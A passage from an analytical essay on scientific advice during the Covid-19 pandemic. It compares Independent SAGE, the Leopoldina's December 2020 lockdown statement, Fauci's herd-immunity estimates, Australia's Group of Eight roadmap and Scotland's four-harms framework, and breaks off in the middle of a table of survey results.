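The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who took part in SAGE, thinks that scientists should not have made such recommendations. He told Clarke that scientific knowledge can help to estimate the harms and benefits of each course of action, but can't determine what people should do unless the answer is "barn-door obvious". Pillay held much the same view before the pandemic, but came to believe that scientists who can explain their work to the public should also explain what it means for policy.

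Lindblom gives advocates a stronger defence than Pillay does. He argued that no analyst has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to work out what serves the public interest, so every analysis serves somebody's interests. Dotson prefers Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" to Pielke's roles. In Dotson's account, the thoughtful partisan admits that their analysis serves particular interests, then helps opposing groups find a policy they can all accept. Policies emerge as people bargain and change their minds, and experts do not have to lay out every option in advance.

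Dotson's example is a toxics institute in Massachusetts, where firms pay fees for using toxic chemicals. The institute's scientists want firms to use less of them, so they help firms find safer substitutes at a reasonable cost rather than beginning by trying to prove how dangerous each chemical is. A company can then agree to switch without agreeing with the scientists about the danger.

Some of Independent SAGE's work fits this description well. When crowds gathered in city parks during lockdown and commentators suggested closing them, the group proposed opening golf courses and playing fields as well, so that people could go outside and still keep apart. Its plan to support people in isolation made a rule easier to follow instead of punishing those who broke it. Zero Covid was less thoughtful in Lindblom's sense, because opponents of restrictions had to accept the group's goal first. The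 group also wrote its reports mainly with universities, unions, teachers and city mayors, and its members name no association of pubs or shops among their examples of partners. The Citizens once promoted the group with a doctored video suggesting that Johnson, Whitty and Vallance had nothing to say about the pandemic. The video was unlikely to win over anyone in government, and The Citizens removed it after complaints.

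Other critics doubt that an honest broker can exist. Melanie Smallman, who studies science and society at University College London, called "Independent SAGE" an oxymoron because she thinks no government adviser can separate science from politics. Boyd said scientists who claim to be independent are probably the most prejudiced. The political theorist Mark Brown and the science studies scholar Darrin Durant also question whether anyone can stand outside a dispute, as brokering seems to require. If they are right, an official committee that offers ministers a list of options is also taking a side, and Independent SAGE was at least easier to recognise as a participant.

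Pielke could accept most of this, since he agrees that advice is never free of values. He defines brokers by what they do with the range of options, which an observer can check without knowing their private opinions. A committee that describes five courses of action, including some its members dislike, leaves ministers more choice than one that recommends a single course, even if both are biased. Some advisers are also less partial than others, even though none is perfectly impartial. Pielke would put people with different political views on the same committee so that they notice what the others leave out.

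He could add that a contest between partisans works only if every important interest has someone arguing for it. Independent SAGE spoke up for clinically vulnerable people, and libertarian scientists and MPs spoke against restrictions, but hardly any scientist reached a large audience with a detailed argument for a position between the two. Ministers also needed someone both sides would trust to say how fast infections were growing.

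The official brokers did not produce a full list of options in 2020 either, as Lindblom's defenders might point out. That is a fair criticism of SAGE, but Independent SAGE could still have moved some way towards brokering without giving up its campaign. Printing Pollock's note at the end of the mask report would have reduced the group's influence a little, but readers would have known that they had a choice to make.

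## Recommendations presented as findings: the Leopoldina in Germany and Anthony Fauci in the United States

Independent SAGE's name misled people, but its reports openly argued for a particular policy. Critics accused Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, and Anthony Fauci, the best-known public health official in the United States, of arguing for a policy while appearing only to report science, which Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy. The Leopoldina had called a lockdown scientifically necessary. Fauci had raised a public estimate partly because opinion polls suggested that Americans were ready to hear a higher one.

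### The statement of 8 December 2020

The Leopoldina became the national academy in 2008, and its statutes require it to advise politicians. By its own count, it published ten short "ad hoc" statements on the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, with contributions from more than 90 scientists. The seventh came out on 8 December 2020. A partial lockdown that began in early November had stopped the steep rise in infections but had not brought them down.

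The Leopoldina's *Coronavirus pandemic* (2020), the official English text, says that "from a scientific perspective it is essential to impose a strict lockdown". The German original, *Coronavirus-Pandemie* (2020), is a little stronger, since "unbedingt notwendig" means absolutely necessary. The same sentence calls the number of new infections far too high, which is a judgement about how much illness a country should accept.

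The Leopoldina proposed two steps. From 14 December, pupils would no longer have to attend school in person, and everyone who could work from home would do so. From 24 December until at least 10 January, non-essential shops would close, and Germany would ban tourist travel and large gatherings.

Most of the evidence concerned contacts between people. Germans had cut their contacts by 63% in the spring lockdown but by only about 43% in November. Belgium and Ireland had cut theirs further in their second lockdowns and had brought infections down faster. In the academy's model, much stricter measures from 14 December would reduce cases to below 50 per million people by January, whereas cases would stay level or fall slightly under the existing rules. The academy admitted that it couldn't predict whether Christmas would push cases up or down.

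They also argued on economic grounds that a strict lockdown would cost more at first but end sooner, and they suggested aiming for a reproduction number of 0.7 to 0.8. The arithmetic supports the point about time. On 9 December Germany reported 20,815 new cases, and the government's target was 50 per 100,000 people a week, or about 5,900 a day. If each round of infection takes five days, reaching the target takes about 18 days with a reproduction number of 0.7, four weeks at 0.8 and two months at 0.9, while at 1 cases don't fall at all. But whether the shorter, stricter lockdown is also cheaper depends on what each kind costs per day, and they gave no figures for that.

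The working group's 34 members included economists, ethicists, psychologists, education researchers, a historian and a theologian as well as virologists and modellers. It was much broader than SAGE, which had left economics to the Treasury. One member was Lothar Wieler, the president of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. In *Wissenschaftliche (Politik-)Beratung in Zeiten von Corona*, a study of the academy's statements, the Tübingen scholars Wiesing, Becker and colleagues (2021) object that Wieler was a senior official of the health ministry, the statement's main addressee. They think the academy should at least have explained why it included him.

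### What Merkel did with it

The next day, Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke in the Bundestag's budget debate. According to the government's transcript, *Rede von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel zum Haushaltsgesetz 2021* (2020), she said she had chosen to study physics in East Germany because people could suspend many things, but not gravity or the speed of light. Shortly afterwards she urged members to take seriously "what science tells us, namely yesterday the Leopoldina". She had placed a recommendation to close shops alongside facts that nobody can vote on, and had treated one academy as speaking for science. She did not claim, as some critics later implied, that a lockdown followed from the laws of physics.

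Other parts of the speech were more careful. Merkel said that if mulled wine stalls meant 590 deaths a day, that was not acceptable "from my point of view", which presented the value judgement as her own. She also did not treat the academy's list as binding. She said that ending compulsory school attendance might be the wrong method, and that the states could start the holidays early or move lessons online instead.

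The statement's influence is hard to judge. On the day it appeared, the health minister, Jens Spahn, was already arguing that a short, comprehensive approach would probably work better, and Saxony had announced its own hard lockdown, according to DW's *Calls grow for harder lockdown in Germany* (2020). The rest of Germany followed later that month. Wiesing and colleagues note that politicians often cited the statement to justify the lockdown, so it was at least useful to people who had other reasons for wanting one.

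### Esfeld, Hirschi and Bogner

Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science at the University of Lausanne and a member of the academy, protested. He wrote in *Wissenschaft und Aufklärung in der Corona-Krise* (Esfeld 2020) that there was no sound scientific justification for trying to stop the virus through central planning and massive intrusions on basic rights. An English essay published by AIER, an American free-market institute, makes the same case in three objections to the statement: that the academy had presented its view as the only scientific one, that it had moved from facts to coercive measures as if there were no gap between them, and that it had lent its reputation to the government during a public controversy.

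The objection about the gap is the strongest, since any recommendation also needs a value judgement, and it holds whatever one thinks of lockdowns.

Esfeld also made an empirical claim that was bold for December 2020, that lockdowns cause the loss of many times more years of life than they save. The AIER essay supports this partly with a review that put the median death rate among infected people at 0.27%. Even at that rate, an epidemic that reached half of Germany's 83 million people would kill about 112,000. The essay is more open than the academy about its standards, since it names a utilitarian test (does the measure do more good than harm?) and a test based on individual freedom. But it treats the answers to both as beyond dispute, so a reader could fairly object that its author also claimed more than the evidence supported.

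Wiesing and colleagues don't take a side on lockdown. They think scientists may make recommendations, but only as if-then statements that state the goal. Certain measures follow if the aim is to minimise deaths, and others follow if people give more weight to the economy and civil liberties. The academy could easily have written, "If Germany wants to get down to 50 cases per 100,000 a week by January, the present rules will not be enough, and a strict lockdown probably would be." This was the government's own target, so naming it would have weakened the recommendation very little.

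The academy did name a goal later. In a preface to the collected statements, its president, Gerald Haug, called the protection of health the "non-negotiable" aim of all measures against the pandemic. Wiesing and colleagues reply that no society treats health this way, or it would ban alcohol and tobacco and severely restrict traffic, and that Germany's constitution puts human dignity first. They also point out that the academy departed from its own rules. The introduction to its fourth statement said that the academy sets out options and elected politicians decide, yet the seventh contained only one course of action. The academy had also skipped the step by which its board normally adopts a working group's text, though Wiesing and colleagues accept time pressure as a reasonable excuse. Their complaint that the statements gave hardly any evidence is less fair, since the seventh names two modelling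 papers and the source of its case data.

The historian Caspar Hirschi went further in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in March 2021. In the passages that Wiesing and colleagues quote, he compared the statement to a manifesto and said that the academy had "staged" a scientific consensus where none was possible, because the authors shared the same values. The range of authors partly counters his criticism, since few advisory groups in the pandemic drew on so many disciplines. But people from different disciplines can still share values, and an economist and a virologist may both be willing to close shops. The statement included no dissenting opinion and did not describe what someone with other priorities might choose.

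The sociologist Alexander Bogner has a broader worry about what he calls the "epistemisation" of politics. In his contribution to Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte's *Wissenschaft, Öffentlichkeit, Demokratie* (2022), he argues that people increasingly treat political problems as questions of knowledge, and that this can polarise a democracy because each side then thinks it is defending the truth. Esfeld's protest illustrates this. He had a good argument about values, but because the academy had claimed that science required a lockdown, he also tried to show that the scientific evidence was against it.

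### The defence, and a new council

In his foreword to the Leopoldina's *Monitoringbericht 2021* (2021), Haug wrote that the academy's scientists had reported the state of research and described realistic options for action. This is a poor description of the December statement. Anne Seibring, the editor of the *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* issue, offers a better defence. She writes that people abused scientists as "lockdown makers" for decisions the scientists had not taken, and that politicians had caused this by appealing to "the science".

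Melanie Brinkmann, a virologist and one of the 34 authors, agrees that politicians should not hide behind a scientific assessment. She told the magazine that scientists can describe a situation and think in scenarios, but politicians must do the weighing and deciding, and may well decide against the advice. The role she describes is close to Pielke's arbiter and hard to reconcile with the sentence she had signed eighteen months earlier.

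The Leopoldina could also point out that it was open about what it wanted, since the title of its statement called for using the holidays for a strict lockdown. The episode also doesn't show that German scientists generally slanted their advice, and a survey in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* (Bienzeisler, 2025) found no sign that they did. The fault lay in the words "from a scientific perspective", which implied that anyone who preferred a different balance of harms had misunderstood the science.

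In December 2021 the German federal government formed a council of experts that included Brinkmann and some members who disagreed with one another publicly. This partly addresses Hirschi's complaint, because people who weigh harms differently are likely to notice when a draft presents one judgement about those harms as a fact. Readers benefit fully only if the published advice also includes the disagreement.

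### Fauci's moving threshold

Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and advised both President Trump and the incoming Biden administration. Throughout 2020, people asked him how many Americans would have to be immune before the epidemic died out. This was the kind of factual question an arbiter answers, and there is a textbook formula for it.

Let *R*₀ be the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each case infects only *R*₀ × (1 − *p*) others. The epidemic shrinks when this falls below 1, which happens when

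*p* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

The threshold is 67% for an *R*₀ of 3, 75% for 4, and 80% for 5. The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that immune people neither catch the virus nor pass it on.

Fauci's estimates of the herd immunity threshold rose over the year. Donald G. McNeil Jr. traced the increase in a New York Times article of 24 December, *How much herd immunity is enough* (2020).

| When in 2020 | What Fauci said was needed |
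|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60 to 70% |
| Around late November | 70 to 75% |
| Mid-December, on CNBC | "75, 80, 85%" |
| The next day, to McNeil | Somewhere between 70 and 90%, perhaps close to 90% |

Fauci told McNeil that he was raising the figure deliberately, partly because of new science and partly on a gut feeling that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he said 70 to 75%. When newer surveys showed that 60% or more would take it, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He still would not say 90%, because he wasn't sure enough people would accept a vaccine and thought the number might discourage them.

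His defenders think he was following the evidence. An article on the DNA Science blog of PLOS, a scientific publisher, explains that a more transmissible variant raises *R*₀ and therefore the threshold, and concludes that Fauci was neither correcting an error nor being evasive. There was a good case for a higher number. The original range assumed an *R*₀ of about 3, based on early data from China and Italy. Scientists later realised that they had undercounted the first wave and that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Experts told McNeil that superspreading events could push *R*₀ to 4, 5 or even 6 where people lived normally. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, agreed that the threshold might be 85% or more, though he called this a "guesstimate".

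This explains why a higher figure was reasonable better than it explains Fauci's timing. By McNeil's account, scientists took about two months to become certain that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, so they knew this well before November. The N501Y mutation was new in December, but Fauci had already begun to raise his figure. The polls fit the timing better, and Fauci gave them as the reason. Both readings are partly right, because he believed the higher number on the evidence but released it in stages according to what he thought people would accept.

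His motive was decent, since vaccines would save lives and he feared that people would give up on a target that looked out of reach. But a listener in November who wanted to know when life would return to normal had no way of knowing that Fauci had adjusted his answer to the polls. In a country of 330 million, the difference between 75% and 85% is 33 million people. After the interview, a sceptic could also wonder whether he had adjusted any other number he gave.

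Fauci could have encouraged vaccination without giving a low number. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that experts did not know the threshold. Lipsitch pointed out that vaccinating nearly everyone at high risk would make Covid a milder disease long before transmission stopped, which is a good reason to get vaccinated whatever the threshold is. The Harvard Gazette (2020) reported that at a Harvard event that December, Fauci still based his timetable for a return to near-normal life on 75 to 80% of people being vaccinated.

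He later adopted something like Lipsitch's approach. In 2021, in remarks quoted in The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity*, he said that people had fixed on a "mystical level of herd immunity" and that he now preferred to tell them infections would fall if enough people got vaccinated. In March 2022 he co-wrote a paper arguing that classical herd immunity against the virus might not be attainable at all, according to NIAID's *NIH Experts Discuss Controlling COVID-19 in Commentary on Herd Immunity* (2022). If so, the single threshold he had been adjusting may never have existed.

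### No American committee to answer for him

A British journalist with the same question could have looked in SAGE's papers once the government began publishing them. Pielke's *The Incredible Absence of U.S. Science Advice and the Covid-19 Pandemic* found no high-level expert body advising the U.S. government on its response. The country has more than 1,000 federal advisory committees, and in 2019 an international index ranked it the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Yet those committees hardly mentioned pandemics between 2012 and 2019.

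Pielke (2021), in *Science Advice and Trust in the U.S. During the Pandemic*, called the United States "almost alone" in lacking an advisory body on Covid and argued that this mattered for public trust. The White House Coronavirus Task Force did not fill that role. By his account, its members were all Trump's political appointees except Fauci, and its job was to lead the response rather than advise on it. Early in 2020 the administration asked the National Academy of Sciences for a standing committee on emerging diseases, but after a burst of activity the committee did very little. By contrast, the long-standing panels that advise regulators on vaccines performed well, which Pielke took as evidence for setting up committees before a disaster.

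Because of this gap, individual officials spoke for science, often on live television. A committee asked for the immunity threshold would probably have published a range with its reasons, and no single member could have adjusted it after reading a poll. But a committee is not a sufficient safeguard, since the Leopoldina's 34 authors had time to discuss their text and still signed a statement that included an overstated claim.

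### A test for stealth advocacy

Outsiders can seldom find out what the advisers secretly wanted, but they can ask whether a statement would change if the speaker's goals changed and the evidence did not. Only a recommendation should change. There is nothing wrong with making one if the speaker presents it as a recommendation, but it becomes a problem when the audience hears it as a finding.

Applied to single claims rather than to whole people or documents, the test sorts most of this material quite easily.

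| Claim | Would it change with the speaker's goals? | How the speaker presented it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans cut contacts by 43% in November | No | As a finding | Finding |
| Stricter rules would bring cases below 50 per million by January | No | As a model result | Finding, as uncertain as the model |
| A strict lockdown is essential "from a scientific perspective" | Yes | As science | Recommendation presented as a finding |
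| 590 deaths a day are not acceptable (Merkel) | Yes | As her own view | Open value judgement |
| Herd immunity needs 70 to 75% (Fauci, November) | Yes, by his own account | As an estimate | Finding adjusted to influence behaviour |
| The real range is 70 to 90% (Fauci, December) | Probably not | As an uncertain estimate | Finding |

People who thought schools and shops mattered more than the Leopoldina did could have accepted all of its data on contacts and still rejected its conclusion. Fauci's case is different because he recommended nothing when he gave the threshold, but the number itself changed with his goals. His case therefore doesn't fit neatly under Pielke's 2007 definition, which concerns advice that narrows a decision-maker's options. It is also worse in one way than what the academy did, because his listeners had only the adjusted figure and could not separate the evidence from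 his goals.

Pielke's own example from the United States is the advice on masks, in which he thinks officials misused science as a façade to protect short supplies of protective equipment. If he is right, they would have given different advice had supplies been plentiful, even though the evidence on masks would have been the same. They could have honestly recommended that the public leave masks for hospitals, which needed them more.

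An adviser can change its advice without failing the test. The Leopoldina opposed closing schools earlier in 2020, but in December it wanted to suspend compulsory attendance. Daily cases had risen from 1,827 in late September to more than 20,000, so people with the same goals throughout could have given both pieces of advice.

### Where the answer is unclear

Nobody can rerun December 2020 to see what advisers with different goals would have said. Fauci's case is unusually clear only because he told a reporter what he had been doing. Otherwise, an observer would have seen his estimate rise as the evidence grew, and would reasonably have concluded that the evidence caused the rise.

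The test is also too strict when everyone shares the speaker's goal. The advice "You need to get to the basement" would change if the speaker wanted people to die in the tornado, but it misleads no one. In December 2020 nearly all Germans wanted fewer deaths and emptier hospitals, so the academy's defenders could argue that it had no need to spell out that goal. But Germans disagreed about how much schooling, income and social contact to give up for it, and the word "essential" obscured that disagreement too.

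Uncertain numbers cause more difficulty. Suppose the evidence left the immunity threshold anywhere between 70% and 90%. An official might say 70% for fear that people would despair, or 90% for fear that they would relax too early. Either answer would be consistent with the evidence, and the choice would depend on which mistake the official feared more, as in the argument from inductive risk. Giving the whole range mostly solves this. Fauci was therefore at fault because he gave the public a narrower and lower range than the one he believed, in order to affect what they would do. It was not a fault that his goals had some influence on his answer, since no adviser can entirely prevent that.

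Selective use of facts is even harder to catch, because each fact can pass the test even when the choice of facts fails it. The Leopoldina printed a graph comparing Germany with Ireland, where a strict autumn lockdown had quickly reduced infections. The graph was accurate, but someone who wanted to keep the shops open would have looked for a country that had managed with milder rules, and that graph might have been accurate too.

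## Advice that set out alternatives: Australia's roadmap and Scotland's four harms

The Leopoldina's December statement set out one course of action. In April 2020, more than 100 Australian researchers gave their government two options and declined to choose between them. The same month, the Scottish government adopted a method for comparing restrictions by the harm each would do. The Australians concentrated on one of the honest broker's two tasks, setting out the options, and the Scots on the other, describing their consequences.

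### A report nobody had ordered

The Group of Eight, an association of Australia's leading research universities, produced its *COVID-19 Roadmap to Recovery* (2020) without a government commission. It convened a taskforce of epidemiologists, economists, philosophers, Indigenous scholars and others, led by Shitij Kapur, the University of Melbourne's dean of medicine, and Vicki Thomson, the association's chief executive. The taskforce wrote the report in less than three weeks and gave it to the federal government at the end of April.

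The members could not meet in person, so they used SWARM, an online platform that a University of Melbourne laboratory had developed over three years with American intelligence research funding. It had a workspace for each of nine main questions. Any member could post a rival draft, and the others rated how ready it was. Members used pseudonyms so that the better-known professors would not dominate. In the second week the organisers added experts to fill gaps, started video calls and dropped some of the anonymity. The association's staff then combined the drafts, and outside reviewers read the result, including the country's chief scientist and the heads of its Business Council and its Council of Social Service.

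The taskforce had several reasons for offering two strategies. Estimates of some crucial quantities, such as the number of carriers, differed by a factor of ten. The prime minister had already set the country's course until 15 May, and the facts might change before then. The taskforce also thought trading off health, the economy and social wellbeing was the government's job and "not the role of researchers".

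### Elimination or controlled adaptation

Australia was in an unusually good position because new cases had fallen from nearly 500 a day in late March to fewer than 25. Under the elimination strategy, each state would keep its restrictions until it had no new local cases, and then for about two more weeks. Under controlled adaptation, the country would start reopening in mid-May, accept a low level of infection and tighten the rules again if cases rose.

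| | Elimination | Controlled adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Continue past mid-May in some states, possibly for another 30 days | Start to lift in phases from 15 May |
| Main benefits | Fewest infections and deaths, and a faster return to normal activity afterwards | Earlier relief, and a country prepared to live with the virus |
| Main costs | A longer lockdown, and travel barriers between states with and without the virus | Slightly more cases and deaths, and stricter rules again after a surge |
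| Main uncertainties | When local cases would reach zero, and how many carriers had no symptoms | Whether people would feel safe enough to resume normal life while cases continued |

Both strategies needed large-scale testing, contact tracing and strict border controls, and both would end with a vaccine. The report described them as points on a continuum.

A different team wrote each strategy's chapter, and the elimination team argued outright that its strategy was best. It started from 50 new cases a day and assumed that each infected person infected 0.5 others, with five days between rounds of infection. Cases then halve every five days, so after 30 days there is less than one new case a day. The team allowed 30 to 60 days for the last state to reach that level.

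It also addressed the worry about carriers without symptoms. Contact tracers need to find chains of infection, and one person with symptoms is enough to reveal a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of infected people, at random, never develop symptoms. Only about one in 240 chains of five people would then stay completely hidden.

The economic argument was less secure. The team put the cost of 30 more days of restrictions at about 2% of GDP. In return, it expected economic activity from August to be around 5% higher each month than under controlled adaptation, and it said elimination would still be better if the gain were only 1%. Let *K* be the cost of the longer lockdown as a share of a year's GDP, *g* the gain in each later month's output, and *n* the number of months. A month's output is about a twelfth of a year's, so elimination pays for itself if

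*g* × *n* / 12 > *K*.

Over the 18 months the team considered, a gain of 5% is worth 7.5% of a year's GDP, far more than the lockdown costs. A gain of 1% is worth only 1.5%, which is less than 2%. Elimination could still be the better option, because controlled adaptation would also keep some restrictions during the extra month, which would put *K* below 2%. But the difference between the two would be much smaller than the chapter suggests.

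### What Australian governments did next

The report went to the health minister, Greg Hunt, and the committee of chief health officers, according to Mamamia, an Australian news site. By then some states had begun relaxing their rules, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, had indicated that national rules would not ease before 11 May. On 8 May he announced a three-step plan for reopening, which was close to controlled adaptation. In July, during a large outbreak in Melbourne, the federal and state leaders adopted the goal of no community transmission, which was close to elimination, though they still called their policy suppression.

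None of this shows that the report influenced governments. They were already planning to ease restrictions in May, and the Melbourne outbreak gave them a separate reason to change the goal in July. The report may have helped ministers think through the choice, but such influence is hard to detect when an adviser recommends nothing, because either decision is consistent with the advice. Independent SAGE made recommendations, so it could at least compare them with what ministers did.

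### Scotland's four harms

Scotland published its framework for decisions on 23 April 2020, a month into lockdown. It divided the damage from the pandemic into four harms:

1. Direct harm to health from Covid.
2. Other harm to health, for example when hospitals postpone treatment or people avoid seeing a doctor.
3. Harm to society, such as isolation and lost schooling.
4. Harm to the economy.

In her foreword, Sturgeon called the framework "very much the first version of what will be a living document", as quoted in The Press and Journal's *In depth*. Unlike the Australian roadmap, it came from inside government. Officials assessed the options, and the Cabinet was supposed to choose among them.

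A later paper, the Scottish Government's *COVID-19* (2020), explains how officials used the method in decisions to ease restrictions between May and September. For each option, they recorded how many people it would affect, which groups and areas those people came from, how often the activity took place, what could reduce the risk, and whether there was another way to achieve the same thing. They then rated the option on each harm. They also considered whether people would understand and obey the rule, and whether its effect on human rights was proportionate.

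The Scottish Government pointed out that reopening schools increases contact well beyond the classroom, because parents can go back to their workplaces. To rate this option, officials therefore had to estimate its effect on the whole epidemic as well as the risk to pupils in class, and compare that with the harm to children's learning and wellbeing. They also tried not to count the same harm twice, since loneliness, for example, is both a social harm and a threat to mental health.

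The table below uses invented ratings, from 0 for no harm to 5 for severe harm, to show how such a comparison might go.

| Option | Covid | Other health | Society | Economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Close pubs and restaurants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Ban indoor visits between households | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Adding up the ratings favours the option of no new measures, but Scottish ministers would probably have rejected it because their policy was to suppress the virus to a very low level and then keep the other harms as small as possible. The other three ratings would have mattered mainly in choosing between the pubs and the household visits. The Scottish Government described a similar approach in a later assessment of its regulations, saying it considered the four harms when different restrictions would have similar effects on transmission.

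The total also rests on a value judgement, because it counts a point of economic harm as equal to a point of Covid harm. SPICe Spotlight's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), a blog post by the Scottish Parliament's researchers, noted that tools for balancing such different issues already existed. These tools can make the weights explicit, but somebody still has to choose them. Scotland's ministers had at least said in public which harm they put first.

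### Hallett's verdict on the framework

In the second volume of her report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) thought the framework was a helpful basis for evaluating the harm done by restrictions. Neither the UK government nor Northern Ireland's executive had a formal equivalent, although from about January 2021 the UK's Covid-19 Taskforce produced packs covering the health, economic and social effects of possible policies. The Scottish Cabinet referred to the four harms within a week of the framework's publication, and the approach informed its decisions until the last legal restriction ended in April 2022.

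She mainly criticised the priority given to Covid itself. Kate Forbes, Scotland's finance secretary, said the reasoning was that suppressing infections would shorten all the other harms. This is partly a prediction, and it may be right for only some measures. Hallett thought this assumption discouraged ministers from asking whether a different measure would balance all four harms better. Ministers who made it would have had little reason to look closely at the first row of the invented table.

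The evidence on the four harms was also uneven. Hallett found little substantive economic modelling in any of the four UK nations, so ministers did not necessarily have good figures on economic harm, even though the framework listed it separately. Scotland's scientific advisory group remained mostly biomedical. The framework treated inequality as a factor within each harm, whereas Wales made it a separate, fifth harm in July 2021. Jim McMenamin of Public Health Scotland recalled "limited deliberation" at advisory meetings about how restrictions affected vulnerable groups.

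The Four Harms Group, which brought officials together to discuss the harms and possible responses, first met on 24 October 2020, the day after the government published its plan for five levels of local restrictions. Hallett called the October start "too late". John Swinney, the deputy first minister, told the Inquiry that advisers had been gathering the material since April. But until October they had no dedicated group in which to challenge one another's comparisons of the harms.

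It is also hard to tell how much the comparisons affected the final choice. Hallett found that the Cabinet often ratified decisions that a few senior ministers and advisers had discussed in "Gold Command" meetings that had no formal minutes. The paper explaining the decisions of May to September did not appear until 11 December, too late for people to take part in those decisions.

### Who decides what makes the list?

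The Australian taskforce considered a third strategy, which some people called "herd immunity", but rejected it at the outset. The virus would have been allowed to spread at a pace that hospitals could manage, and close to 15 million Australians would have caught it. About 40,000 of them would have died at the 0.27% fatality rate in the review that Esfeld's essay used, or 150,000 at the 1% rate in SAGE's worst case.

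The taskforce cited the deaths, the disruption to healthcare and the unequal effects, and noted that the government had also ruled the strategy out. The elimination chapter added that an uncontrolled epidemic would do at least three times the economic damage. So readers could see that the taskforce had left out an option and why. SAGE's modellers had neglected lockdown in March 2020 without giving ministers any such explanation. Still, the rejected strategy had no chapter or team of its own, so readers who favoured it would have found only the case against it.

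The taskforce also excluded the option because it thought a vaccine was likely within a year or two. It said that the country would have to revisit its strategies if a vaccine became unlikely. This is a good way to leave out an option, because ministers then know when to reconsider it.

A committee can go further and publish its criteria for including strategies before it starts. It might include every strategy that a substantial group of qualified experts supports, unless ministers have publicly ruled it out, and list the strategies it excludes, with reasons. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a substantial group, but critics could challenge the rule or how the committee applied it, which is much easier than proving that the members were biased.

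Mixing members by politics as well as discipline, as Pielke recommends, would also help, and he wants governments to explain how they select advisers. The Group of Eight had a good mix of disciplines but drew most of its members from eight research universities. The reviewers from business and welfare groups saw the report only after others had settled its two strategies. The platform could also have worked against members in the minority, since anyone in the group could post a rival draft but the group's ratings helped decide which drafts survived.

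Some of the most useful options may be ones that nobody is arguing about yet. In a column in the University of Colorado collection, Pielke describes how substitutes for the chemicals destroying the ozone layer helped to break a political stalemate. The roadmap made a modest attempt at this by proposing research into combinations of testing and quarantine that might let people travel before there was a vaccine. Scotland's list was weaker here. Forbes told the Inquiry that the government had often compensated people for harm caused by restrictions when earlier investment in technology for contact tracing and remote learning could have prevented some of it. By the time officials were comparing restrictions in the autumn, it was too late for investments that ministers had needed to make in the spring.

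### Equal space and equal merit

The roadmap gave elimination 32 pages and controlled adaptation 25, and its summary promised a "balanced case" for both. A reader could conclude that the experts thought the two strategies were about equally good. If the evidence clearly favoured one, presenting them this way would be false balance.

The report was divided on this. Its summary described a delicate trade-off between health, the economy and social wellbeing. But according to the elimination chapter, a few more weeks of lockdown would bring fewer deaths and a stronger economy, so there was hardly a trade-off. A minister would have missed how confident the elimination team was by reading only the summary, and might have thought the question settled after reading only that team's chapter.

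The report's summary called elimination a "conceivable, and some would say desirable" option. The University of Adelaide, one of the eight universities, dropped "some would say" in its announcement, *Two options for COVID-19 Roadmap to Recovery* (2020), which said the report called elimination "conceivable and desirable".

The experts could have kept both strategies and reported how many of them expected elimination to succeed within 60 days, or how many thought it would cost less by the end of 2021. Dropping the less popular strategy would have hidden useful information about their disagreement. The platform already collected ratings of drafts, so adding these questions should not have been difficult. Readers could then have seen where most of the experts agreed on the facts and where the choice depended on values. Equal space is easier to defend when the choice depends on values than when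 it depends on facts most experts accept, as in Pielke's tornado example, where people don't need a balanced case for staying upstairs.

The summary avoided the worst kind of false balance by stating plainly that elimination should lead to fewer infections and deaths, and that the alternative would let restrictions end sooner. It did not tell ministers which of these mattered more.

### Three weeks in March

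The Australians needed nearly three weeks to produce their report, and they had that time because restrictions had already brought cases down. In England, infections had grown about a hundredfold in the three weeks before lockdown, so a government that waited for a similar report before acting would have faced a much larger epidemic by the time the report arrived.

Scotland had no framework when it closed its schools. On 17 March the Cabinet agreed to consider the advantages and drawbacks of closing them over the coming days. Sturgeon and Swinney then discussed it informally, and the next day Sturgeon announced that schools would probably close that Friday. Wales also closed its schools without first assessing the effect on children. Hallett accepted that many decision-makers may have felt they had no time for formal assessments, but thought they could have commissioned these earlier.

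Advisers had more time in February. SAGE had begun meeting two months before lockdown, so a broader group starting work in early February could have compared strategies by the end of the month. It would have known less about the virus than the Australians did in April, and its estimates would have been rougher. But even without a precise death rate, it could have listed closing schools, restricting travel and isolating the sick as options, and begun asking whom each would hurt.

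Preparation can save some of that time. The Australian taskforce already had its platform, but in its second week it was still recruiting experts it lacked. Pielke suggests keeping an up-to-date list of people to call on. Hallett recommends that each UK government agree in advance on a framework for identifying the people most at risk from a disease or from the measures against it.

An honest broker's advice can also be much shorter than the roadmap. Vallance and Whitty described two ways of controlling the autumn epidemic in a single email. If even that takes too long, a government can act first and use the time it gains to compare the alternatives. In March 2020, ministers could have closed schools for a fixed period and asked a mixed panel to report on ways of reopening before the period ended. Without a fixed end date, a temporary closure can continue simply because nobody has compared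 it with anything else.

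## What surveys and experiments show about advisers' roles and public trust

The researchers behind Australia's roadmap agreed among themselves to leave the choice to ministers. Most scientists who spoke publicly about Covid belonged to no such group and had to work out their own role. Between 21 December 2022 and 30 January 2023, Bienzeisler surveyed 205 American and 174 German scientists who had published Covid research in medical journals about how they saw their role.

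### How Covid researchers see themselves

The scientists rated nine statements about their part in public debates, from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (complete agreement). Three statements concerned political involvement, such as fighting for one's political convictions. Three concerned neutrality, such as taking care not to give political advice. The other three concerned what Bienzeisler calls epistemic authority (here meaning treating one's own expertise as a basis for deciding policy), such as showing politicians and society "the best way forward".

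Bienzeisler then used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups. The table gives each group's average scores.

| Group | Share | Political involvement | Neutrality | Epistemic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
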